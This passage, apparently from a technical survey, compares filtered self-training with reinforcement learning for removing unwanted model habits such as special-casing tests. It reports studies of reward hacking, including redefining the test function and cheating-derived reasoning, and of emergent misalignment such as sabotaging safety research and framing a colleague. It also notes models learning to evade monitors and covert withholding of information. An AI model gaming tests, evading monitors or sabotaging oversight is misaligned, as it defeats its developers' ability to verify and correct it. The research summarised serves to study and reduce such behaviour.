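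*Llama 2* hints that preference training narrows a model's outputs. After this training, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 candidates from the chat model was 1.2 to 1.3, above the usual range. The team concluded that developers with limited compute need to readjust the temperature over successive rounds.

### Adding other data

Mixing in data from outside the loop can limit the loss of variety. When Ferbach and colleagues retrained their picture model on two parts real pictures to one part selected outputs, the ten kinds of object stayed about equally common. The average reward still rose before levelling off.

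They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of selected samples to reference samples, which can be real data or outputs of the original model. If $\lambda < 1/(n-1)$, then after any number of rounds

$$D(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\ln\bigl(1 - \lambda(n-1)\bigr),$$

where $p_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution. This is a guarantee for very cautious mixtures. With ten candidates per selection, it applies only if selected samples make up less than a tenth of the data. At 5%, the drift is at most 0.64 nats. Larger shares may also be stable, as they were in the picture experiment, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

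Staying close to the original model is only partly desirable, because the original model special-cases. If a tenth of each round's data consists of the original model's unfiltered programs, and a fifth of those are special cases, then 2% of the data will be special cases even when the filter is perfect on the rest. More rounds won't lower that share. The added data should therefore protect other abilities without showing the unwanted behaviour. Chua and colleagues used ordinary instructions for this. The Hy-Embodied team mixed its million reasoning examples with direct answers, so that the model would learn to do both.

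Extra real data may not make up for a bad filter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studied image models trained on samples that an attacker had helped select. Adding real images brought the models' outputs closer to the distribution of real images, but a limited number was not enough to undo the attack.

### When to stop

The ReST-EM researchers trained on 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Performance on these problems rose steadily with each round. On new mathematics problems, however, most of the improvement came in the first round, with small gains afterwards, and on new programming problems, the second round made the model worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, which would affect programming more because it had fewer training problems. The coding example has only 1,000 tasks, so its developers would be wise to write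 new ones for each round.

The researchers also compared repeated rounds with a single round that sampled three times as many solutions per mathematics problem. The single round gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three, so three rounds did slightly better for the same amount of sampling. But these differences are small. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. The researchers attributed this to variation between runs, but lacked the resources to repeat them. The Hy-Embodied team stopped after one cycle, which they considered sufficient.

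Developers who use the filter's own scores to decide when to stop tend to run too many rounds, because those scores can improve while the model does not. The Llama 2 team used its latest reward models to choose between candidate versions, but had people check the major ones. It also scored outputs with a second reward model, trained on different data, and saw no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. Even so, Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when measured with GPT-4 than with the team's own reward model.

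Once the behaviour is rare, it is also hard to tell whether another round has helped. If the filter's misses are independent, a third round would lower the coding model's rate from 0.28% to 0.03%. But even if that round did nothing, there would be about a 6% chance of finding no special cases in 1,000 new programs. Each extra round also has drawbacks, and if the filter consistently misses some forms of the behaviour, more rounds can push the rate back up slightly.

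### Training on unfiltered outputs

Skipping the filter can have very bad results, though developers might be tempted to do it once a model rarely misbehaves. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, gives an example. The researchers had the model GLM-4.6 attempt changes that programmers had made to real software projects. GLM-4.6 also compared each attempt with the programmers' version and scored it from 0 to 1. Attempts that scored below 0.8 got feedback and up to three rounds of revision, and the researchers discarded those that still scored below 0.8.

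They then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own examples, either with or without this filter.

| Benchmark | Before training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software projects) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
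| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The filter made a large difference, mainly by preventing damage. Training on the filtered examples raised the average by only 0.016 over the original model. Excluding SciCode, the average fell from 0.491 to 0.485.

Unfiltered self-training leaves a model unchanged on average only for the first step, so the collapse without a filter does not contradict that earlier result. The paper lists two passes over the data, and with only 1,181 examples the model could have learned a lot from individual failures. The agents also worked in different software from that used for the SWE-bench test. The paper attributes the collapse to the low quality of the unfiltered examples and does not separate this from the other possible causes.

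The kind of task also affected the results. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, training on 2,786 examples based on single changes lowered GLM-4.6's average score from 0.441 to 0.315, while training on 239 examples based on chains of related changes raised it to 0.475.

This filter checked whether the work was good. A judge that looks only for special cases would let ordinary bugs through in every round, so a separate quality check matters more when developers repeat the procedure.

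### How the goblins spread

A habit can also build up over several generations of models because nobody is filtering for it. OpenAI first looked into its models' use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

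The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that mentions of creatures were concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which added a prompt telling the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

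The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt during training. Steering prompts rely on the same kind of carry-over, though in this case it was unintentional.

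OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, some of the playful outputs contained goblins, and the model began to produce more outputs with goblins. Some of its outputs then became supervised fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. A weak preference can compound in such a loop. If each round raises the odds of a creature appearing by 10%, ten rounds multiply them by 2.6, though no single round would look suspicious. OpenAI did not measure how much of the increase came from reused outputs and how much came directly from reinforcement learning.

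When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics too. A filter for only the two original words would have missed these, while one for every animal would have removed good examples, such as those that mentioned frogs for a legitimate reason. Somebody therefore had to check how the model was using each word before adding it to the filter list.

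OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions. The instruction did not change the model, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions.

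## Compared with reinforcement learning from a learned reward

The coding model's developers could use reinforcement learning instead of a filtered dataset. A reward model or judge would score each program soon after the coding model wrote it, and the developers would use each batch of scores to update the coding model. For a single prompt, the first update has the same direction under both methods. Later updates differ because reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples and also learns from the bad ones.

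### The case for each method

Developers often choose filtered retraining because it is simple. Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning are separate steps, and a team can rerun one without changing the others. Training is stable because the model only imitates accepted outputs, and nothing pushes a probability down without limit. The whole training set also exists before training starts, so somebody can read a few hundred accepted programs and delete any that use lookup tables. A reinforcement learning run can save its samples too, but the model has usually learned from a program by the time anyone reads it.

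Filtering can also take fewer resources at scale. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive way to scale reasoning, so it uses reinforcement learning to teach reasoning and then uses filtered samples to build a large training set.

Supporters of reinforcement learning object that filtering wastes the 2,000 special-cased programs, which took as much compute to generate as the others. Reinforcement learning uses them as evidence of what to avoid. It also keeps sampling from the current model during training, so it trains against the mistakes the model still makes. It can use a graded score, so that an excellent program counts for more than a barely acceptable one.

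GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, has all of these features. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, scores them, and gives each answer an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

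Suppose the coding model writes eight programs for one task, six honest ones with a reward of 1 and two special-cased ones with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each honest program gets an advantage of +0.58 and each special-cased one gets −1.73. The two special-cased programs together carry as much weight as the six honest ones. Filtered fine-tuning would give each honest program a weight of 1 and ignore the other two. If all eight programs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO.

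### Learning from the same samples

Chaudhry gave filtered retraining and GRPO the same counting problems and answer checker. The original model solved 67.3% of new problems. After one round of filtered retraining it solved between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the training problems, while GRPO reached 74.3% to 78.8%. The gap was widest on the hardest third of the problems, where the original model scored 29%, the filtered models 23–30% and the GRPO models 41–58%. Poor tuning of the filtered method probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for it on each set of training problems and only one recipe for GRPO.

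The filtered method had other handicaps. It kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated its training set, and it drew all its samples at the start, from the original model. Chaudhry cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which filtered training was competitive with GRPO and PPO, but they resampled from the current model at every iteration and used about 860,000 problems, compared with Chaudhry's 100. Chaudhry's result may therefore be due as much to reusing one batch of samples from the original model as to reinforcement learning.

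Resampling three times still left about 70% of the gap. The rest could come from learning from wrong answers, refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, or using a higher learning rate. The experiment does not separate these effects, but Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers separately. They found that training that only made wrong answers less likely often matched full GRPO, while training that only reinforced correct answers improved the model's first attempt but made it less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

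Chaudhry's GRPO models did not solve a wider range of problems than the original model, which solved 98% of a sample when given 64 attempts at each problem, compared with about 96% for the GRPO models. GRPO made the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. This is a limitation when the goal is to teach new skills, but a developer removing a habit mostly wants reliability. The coding model can already write honest programs, and the developer needs it to do so every time.

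Supervised training can also make some use of failed outputs. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of a coding agent's failed attempts. They left the wrong steps in the text but excluded them from the loss, so the agent learned to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. The share of software problems solved rose by 2.4% with ordinary rejection sampling and by 3.7%, to 32.2%, with this method.

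### Repairing two misbehaving models

The experiments so far tested skill. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* compares the methods on unwanted behaviour that the researchers planted in models so they could measure its removal.

The researchers first planted a habit of cheating on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned models on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or fake grading code. In the training answers, the reasoning mentioned the cue partway through and ended on the wrong option. They then used 1,000 other questions with cues to repair the models.

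The second habit came from fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. A judge marked 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned, up from about 1.5% before the fine-tuning. Unlike the first habit, this one had no trigger, so the repair data were 500 general safety questions.

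For the supervised repair, GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for the multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the safety answers. The supervised results therefore test retraining on other models' outputs, not on the model's own. The reinforcement learning used an answer check as the reward for the first habit and a score from a GPT-4o-mini judge for the second, rather than a reward model trained on preferences.

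The researchers also introduced PEARL, a version of GRPO that trains a model to recover from a bad start. They took the misbehaving model's saved bad answers, cut each off at a random point, and had the model being repaired continue from there. They scored only the continuation and compared it with other continuations from the same point. For each prompt, the model generated one ordinary group of answers and two groups with bad openings.

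The table shows how often a cue made a model switch from a right answer to the planted wrong one, and how accurate the model was without cues. A warm start means one pass of supervised training before reinforcement learning. PEARL had no warm start here.

| Model state | GPT-OSS-20B: followed cue | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B: followed cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
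| After planting the habit | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Supervised repair | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| GRPO, no warm start | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO, warm start | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, supervised repair and GRPO did about equally well, and both made the model less likely to follow cues than before. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO without a warm start collapsed. The model kept following cues and lost almost half its accuracy on ordinary questions.

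The researchers think GRPO collapsed on the misbehaving Qwen model because it had too few good answers to compare with the bad ones. The model answered only 9.7% of questions correctly when a cue was present. If it had that chance of being correct on every attempt, about two-thirds of its four-answer groups would contain no correct answer. But GPT-OSS-20B started only a little higher, at 14%, and trained without trouble, so a shortage of good answers cannot be the whole explanation. The warm start prevented the collapse, but accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with supervised repair alone.

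The warm start had the opposite effect on the insecure-code model. After supervised repair, 3.8% of its answers were misaligned. GRPO left 3.2% misaligned with a warm start and 0.25% without one, while PEARL left 1.0% with and 0.13% without. This model already gave acceptable answers about 70% of the time, so GRPO had enough good answers to reinforce without a warm start. Part of the difference is probably variation between runs, because another warm-started GRPO run in the same paper ended at 0.75%. The lowest rates also represent very few misaligned answers, since 0.25% of 800 is two.

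The GPT-4o-mini judge supplied the reward and also graded the results, which could have favoured reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore regraded the warm-started models with three other judges. The rates changed a good deal, but PEARL still did better than GRPO, which did better than supervised repair.

### Whether the repair lasts

Developers often fine-tune a model again after repairing it, which can bring back a removed behaviour. The researchers tested this by training the repaired models on more of the data that had caused the problem. For the insecure-code behaviour, the table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after different amounts of this training.

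| GPT-OSS-20B | No further training | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never repaired | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Supervised repair | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| GRPO, warm start | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| GRPO, no warm start | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| PEARL, warm start | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| PEARL, no warm start | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

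All of the repairs gave some protection. After training on the same insecure code, even the model with the supervised repair had a rate well below the original model's. Reinforcement learning protected better, and PEARL protected best. PEARL drew 24 samples per prompt while GRPO drew 8, which explains some of PEARL's lead. When GRPO also drew 24, its final rate fell from 3.2% to 1.5%, still above PEARL's 0.12%.

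PEARL's advantage comes from more than showing the model bad openings. The researchers also trained a supervised version on the same kind of openings, each followed by a fixed corrective sentence and a good answer. This version started at 1.6%, close to warm-started PEARL, but rose to 12.5% after 18,000 examples. Practising recovery in its own words seems to have protected the model better than copying a recovery that another model wrote.

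In a side experiment on Qwen3-8B, the researchers tested a method closer to self-training, labelled SFT-Self, which is apparently supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. Misalignment stayed near or below 1–2% through 30,000 examples of insecure code, about the same as with GRPO. The insecure code had a weaker effect on this model, producing only 13–14% misalignment even without any repair. Still, the result suggests that supervised repair may have lasted poorly on GPT-OSS-20B partly because it used another model's answers.

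Reinforcement learning had less of an advantage for the cue-following habit. After training on 2,000 more cheating examples, GPT-OSS-20B followed cues 35.5% of the time if it had been repaired with supervised training, 36.3% if repaired with GRPO and 21.8% if repaired with PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, supervised repair lasted longest. After 500 examples, the models repaired with supervised training and PEARL both followed cues about 7.5% of the time, but after 2,000 the supervised one did so much less often.

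The researchers attribute that result to supervised data that targeted the cue directly. But PEARL trained on the same questions with the same cues, so targeting the cue cannot by itself explain the result. GPT-5's worked reasoning may explain the difference, since it gave the small model a complete example of how to ignore the cue and solve the problem, but this is a guess that the experiment did not test.

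Unrelated training can also bring a habit back, or remove it. Training on 6,000 ordinary mathematics and coding examples raised cue-following in GPT-OSS-20B from 5.9% to 11.1% after supervised repair, from 6.6% to 12.4% after GRPO, and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. In the collapsed Qwen model, cue-following fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, and its accuracy recovered. The examples contained no cues, so ordinary reasoning practice reduced cue-following in this small model, which GRPO had failed to do. The insecure-code habit did not return after this kind of training under any of the methods.

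### Behaviour too rare to sample

If the coding model special-cases only once in 5,000 answers, neither method provides much training signal. Collecting more bad programs would help reinforcement learning but not filtering, which discards them.

In RePULSe, the method of Zhao and colleagues, the second model that searches for bad outputs aims to produce each output $y$ with probability proportional to

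$$p(y \mid x)\, e^{-k\,r(x,y)},$$

where $p$ is the model under repair, $r$ is the reward and $k$ sets how strongly low rewards attract it. If honest programs score 1 and special cases score 0, then $k = 8.5$ turns a rate of one in 5,000 into about one in two. The factor $p$ keeps the search on bad outputs that the model might really produce. Training then combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a second term that lowers the probability of the outputs found. As the model improves, the second model looks for whatever bad outputs remain.

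Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a small model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate exactly the total probability of completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this total quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended with a far lower total and nearly the same average reward.

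Zhao and colleagues then used reward models trained on preferences, so this experiment strictly tests reinforcement learning from a learned reward. One language model had 135 million parameters and wrote answers of at most 20 tokens, and the other had about 1 billion and wrote at most 100. RePULSe gave fewer very low-scoring answers for the same average performance, although it made only half as many updates to the main model. It made fewer updates because each one needs two sets of samples, and they held the total number of samples equal. RePULSe also appeared to resist an automated attack better, but they tested that on only ten prompts.

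RePULSe's gains depended on training the model until further updates would have helped little. In settings where the model was still improving quickly, the loss from halving the number of updates outweighed any gain from RePULSe. The second model also has to find some bad outputs to start learning from, which gets harder if the original model already behaves well. Developers would have to keep a capable version of the second model from leaking, because it would be trained to misbehave.

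### Dropping bad answers or penalising them

When a monitor flags an answer as cheating during reinforcement learning, developers can leave it out of the update, as a filter would, or give it a low reward. Researchers compared the two in 2025 by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that had a loophole: the model could redefine the function that ran the tests so that any answer passed. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated on about 79% of new problems.

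When the check for cheating was exact, penalizing flagged answers kept the cheating rate near zero, while dropping them left it at 0.9% and rising slowly during training. The rate rose even though no successful cheat contributed to an update, because the model also wrote answers that solved the problem properly but still redefined the test function. These answers were correct, so they stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, which reinforced the tampering. A filter on the coding model could have the same gap if it accepted programs with an unused special case.

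Penalising flagged answers still protected against cheating better than dropping them when the monitors were less accurate. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged answers and in one that penalised them. In one of these runs, the monitor began flagging more than half of all answers, and the cheats it missed had more influence in the small batches that remained.

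Penalising flagged answers damaged programming skill more than dropping them did, because a penalty trains the model away from any honest answer flagged by mistake, while dropping only loses a training example. With equally accurate monitors, models trained by dropping scored about 2.3 points higher on the task. Dropping therefore suits a monitor that raises many false alarms, and penalties suit one that misses a lot, but each monitor had only a few runs, so these are tendencies at best. Training hard against any monitor can also teach a model to avoid being flagged instead of behaving well.

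### Forgetting other skills

Removing an unwanted behaviour is little use if the model also forgets how to program. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured forgetting by training models on one task and testing them on others, including mathematics and two safety tests. They compared GRPO with supervised training on correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved slightly.

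| Model and task trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
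| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues also trained the model on its own correct answers, sampled once at the start (one round of rejection sampling fine-tuning). For a similar gain on the new task, this caused much more forgetting than GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same performance. When they drew new samples before each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting and was as accurate as training on the larger model's answers. They tested this on two Qwen models and two of the tasks.

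Experiments mostly ruled out other explanations for why GRPO forgets less. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimates learned the new tasks less well but forgot almost as little. That leaves GRPO's use of fresh samples as the main cause.

To explain why fresh samples matter, Chen and colleagues simulated a model with one cluster of outputs for its old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised examples came only from the new task, and training on them drew probability away from the old cluster. On-policy training shifted the new cluster to fit the task and left the old one almost unchanged. With a single cluster, supervised training preserved old knowledge slightly better, so the explanation assumes that a model can keep old and new behaviour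 apart, which Chen and colleagues think is realistic for language models.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, link forgetting to how far training moves the model, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. They argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards the solution nearest the original model, while supervised training can end up arbitrarily far away. Chen and colleagues found that forgetting did not always track KL divergence in their experiments.

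In principle, filtered self-training should do well by this measure, because a perfect filter's target is the closest distribution to the original model's that has no bad outputs. The forgetting in Chen and colleagues' one-round version probably arises while training towards that target, as the model makes repeated passes over a limited set of increasingly stale samples. If so, the coding model's developers could avoid most of it by resampling between passes, using a fraction of the compute needed to sample at every step.

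Developers could also mix the model's own answers to unrelated prompts into the retraining data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on models learning a series of tasks. In the hardest case, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on earlier tasks by 13.9 points on average. Adding the model's own outputs on those tasks reduced the drop to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.3 points with a budget of 1%. The paper attributes the improvement to the data coming from the model itself, not just to the data's quality. Quality evidently matters too, because replaying low-scoring outputs worked worse than replaying the original training examples.

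### Using both in sequence

Many developers use both methods. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used rewritten answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* put filtered retraining between two stages of reinforcement learning.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, also starts with supervised training on filtered examples, then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the safety rules. OpenAI trained versions with only one stage and found that each stage helped, but using both worked better. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied the method to covert actions such as withholding information from users. The training made these actions much rarer but did not eliminate them.

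*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines a version in which a stronger model writes the reasoning and a weaker one learns from it. A reward model filters these examples and can also supply the reward for GRPO. Using the same reward model for both stages is convenient, but if it fails to recognise some bad outputs, the filter would keep them and reinforcement learning would then reward the weaker model for producing more of them.

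The supervised stage is most useful when the model rarely behaves well on its own, as with the cue-following Qwen model. The insecure-code model, which already behaved well most of the time, ended up better without it.

| Condition | Method it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers are common and the filter is accurate | Filtered retraining | It is simple, and one or two rounds may be enough |
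| Developers need to inspect the data before training | Filtered retraining | The whole dataset exists in advance |
| The model almost never behaves well | Supervised examples first, then perhaps reinforcement learning | GRPO needs some good answers to compare with the bad ones |
| Bad answers are very rare | Reinforcement learning with a deliberate search for bad outputs | A filter would discard whatever the search found |
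| The behaviour is broad, and later training may bring it back | Reinforcement learning, especially from bad openings | PEARL's repair lasted longest on the insecure-code model |
| A specific cue triggers the behaviour in a small model | Supervised repair may be enough | It outlasted PEARL on Qwen3-4B |
| The monitor misses many bad answers | Penalties within reinforcement learning | Fewer runs ended in widespread cheating |
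| The monitor flags many good answers | Dropping flagged answers | False alarms do less damage to skill |
| Other skills must survive | Reinforcement learning, or filtered retraining with fresh samples for each pass | Stale samples cause more forgetting |

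## When acceptable answers come from bad reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. The coding model might notice that a test wrongly expects "False" for 7, plan a special case to get past it, then change course and write a correct function. A filter that checks only the finished program would keep this response. Training on it would make the model more likely to write the whole response, including the plan to cheat.

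If $r$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the program, the log-probability that fine-tuning raises has two parts:

$$\log P(r, y \mid x) = \log P(r \mid x) + \log P(y \mid x, r).$$

The first part trains the model to reason as it did in the kept examples, and the second trains it to write the kept program after that reasoning. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, so it can supply most of the training tokens.

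Filters that check only the final answer are standard in skills training, and *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) includes such a filter in its definition of rejection sampling fine-tuning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that solve science benchmark questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving the answer. It conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages this, because the reward for matching the answer is the same for either method. Safety training can have the same problem. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) lists incorrect reasoning followed by a safe answer as one of two main errors that remained after fine-tuning on reasoning.

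Models can also learn from reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned more from all 1,000 reasoning traces than from just the 421 with correct answers, although some of the gain may come from having more data.

### Honest programs that taught cheating

In 2025, researchers tested whether training on honest programs alone could make a model cheat more. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with the tests included in the prompt, and at least one test was wrong. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, the model special-cased a test in 28% of its answers, according to a judge.

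The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining cheats. They then read much of the dataset, searching the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three special cases that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning and an honest program.

They fine-tuned one copy of the model with the encouraging prompt and another without it, then tested both on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained with the prompt cheated less than the original model, as one would expect from training on honest programs, but the copy trained without it cheated significantly more.

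The reasoning in the 146 examples suggests why. Half of the examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one example, the model noticed that a test required 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It considered a workaround, then returned the true minimum. In another, the model planned to return the wrong value that the tests required, but wrote correct code. A filter that rejects special-casing would rightly accept both programs.

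Most of the examples were less striking. A reader asked for a random sample, and one of the researchers classed two of the ten examples as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent.

A small calculation shows how honest programs could have this effect. Suppose a model's reasoning focuses on passing the tests in 10% of its attempts, and it cheats in 50% of those attempts and 2% of the others, for an overall cheating rate of 6.8%. If an encouraging prompt raises the share of test-focused attempts to 60%, they still make up 43% of the attempts left after a perfect filter removes the cheating ones.

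Suppose that training copies this reasoning well but only partly breaks the link between test-focused reasoning and cheating, so that the two cheating rates fall to 30% and 1%. If the prompt is removed during training, the model uses test-focused reasoning 43% of the time without encouragement, and its overall cheating rate doubles to 13.6%. If the prompt is kept, the model can learn to pay extra attention to tests only in response to the prompt. If its ordinary reasoning then stays as it was, the overall rate falls to 3.9%.

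A model that fit the training examples exactly would never cheat in either case, because none of the examples contain cheating. The experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have reversed the increase.

### Results on other models, and objections

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's 146 examples. With the prompt removed, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

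The same calculation can produce this pattern. A model that focuses on the tests 40% of the time, and cheats in 90% of those cases, starts with a cheating rate of 37%. Training on the same examples would lower the rate to 13.6%, because the model has little test-focused reasoning left to learn and much cheating to unlearn. A reader of the study similarly suggested that the starting rate determines whether cheating rises or falls. If so, retraining would be more dangerous for models that rarely cheat than for models that cheat often.

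Text can sometimes transmit a trait with no visible connection to it, but the researchers expected this to happen only between copies of the same model. Since the examples also affected different models, the researchers concluded that the visible reasoning was at least part of the cause. Hidden transmission may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

Some readers objected that the judge might have missed cheats. The researchers answered that they had checked the small dataset by hand. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and identifying the cheat didn't require a judge.

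Another reader suspected that the filter had changed the mix of problems by dropping those on which the model tended to cheat. Selecting from ten samples per problem reduces this risk, because even a problem with many cheating answers usually has an honest one to keep.

The most useful missing experiment is training on the programs alone. If the reasoning causes the increase, removing the reasoning should eliminate most of it, as several readers predicted. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but have no result from it. They also don't think this mechanism explains cheating in today's leading models. Developers would rarely encourage cheating while collecting honest answers, but a prompt that stresses passing the tests could have a milder version of the same effect.

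### Misalignment that outlasts the cheating

Models that learn to cheat can also have broader faults, which a filter for cheating is not designed to detect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told models about possible cheats, either in a prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's real coding environments. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

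The researchers then removed the cheating episodes and trained a model on the rest, but some misalignment remained. The honest episodes might have contained reasoning shaped by the habit of cheating, as GPT-4o-mini's did, or they might have carried the trait without any visible sign. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Other groups have had mixed success in reproducing the original misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, but average misalignment over six tests reached only 6.4% in the worst run. With synthetic documents instead, one run reached 12.8%, mostly because the model framed a colleague 65%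 of the time in one test.

A second group trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wider range of coding environments without telling them about the cheats. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But their scores on the same kinds of misalignment test stayed near zero or were no worse than before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples.

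Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clear increase in misalignment when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with wrong tests, using five separate runs for each condition. The increase occurred as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

These studies used different prompts, models and training data, so none of them establishes when cheating spreads to broader misalignment. The coding model's developers would need to test for such misalignment separately, because a low rate of special-casing is only weak evidence against it.

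### Filtering or rewriting the reasoning

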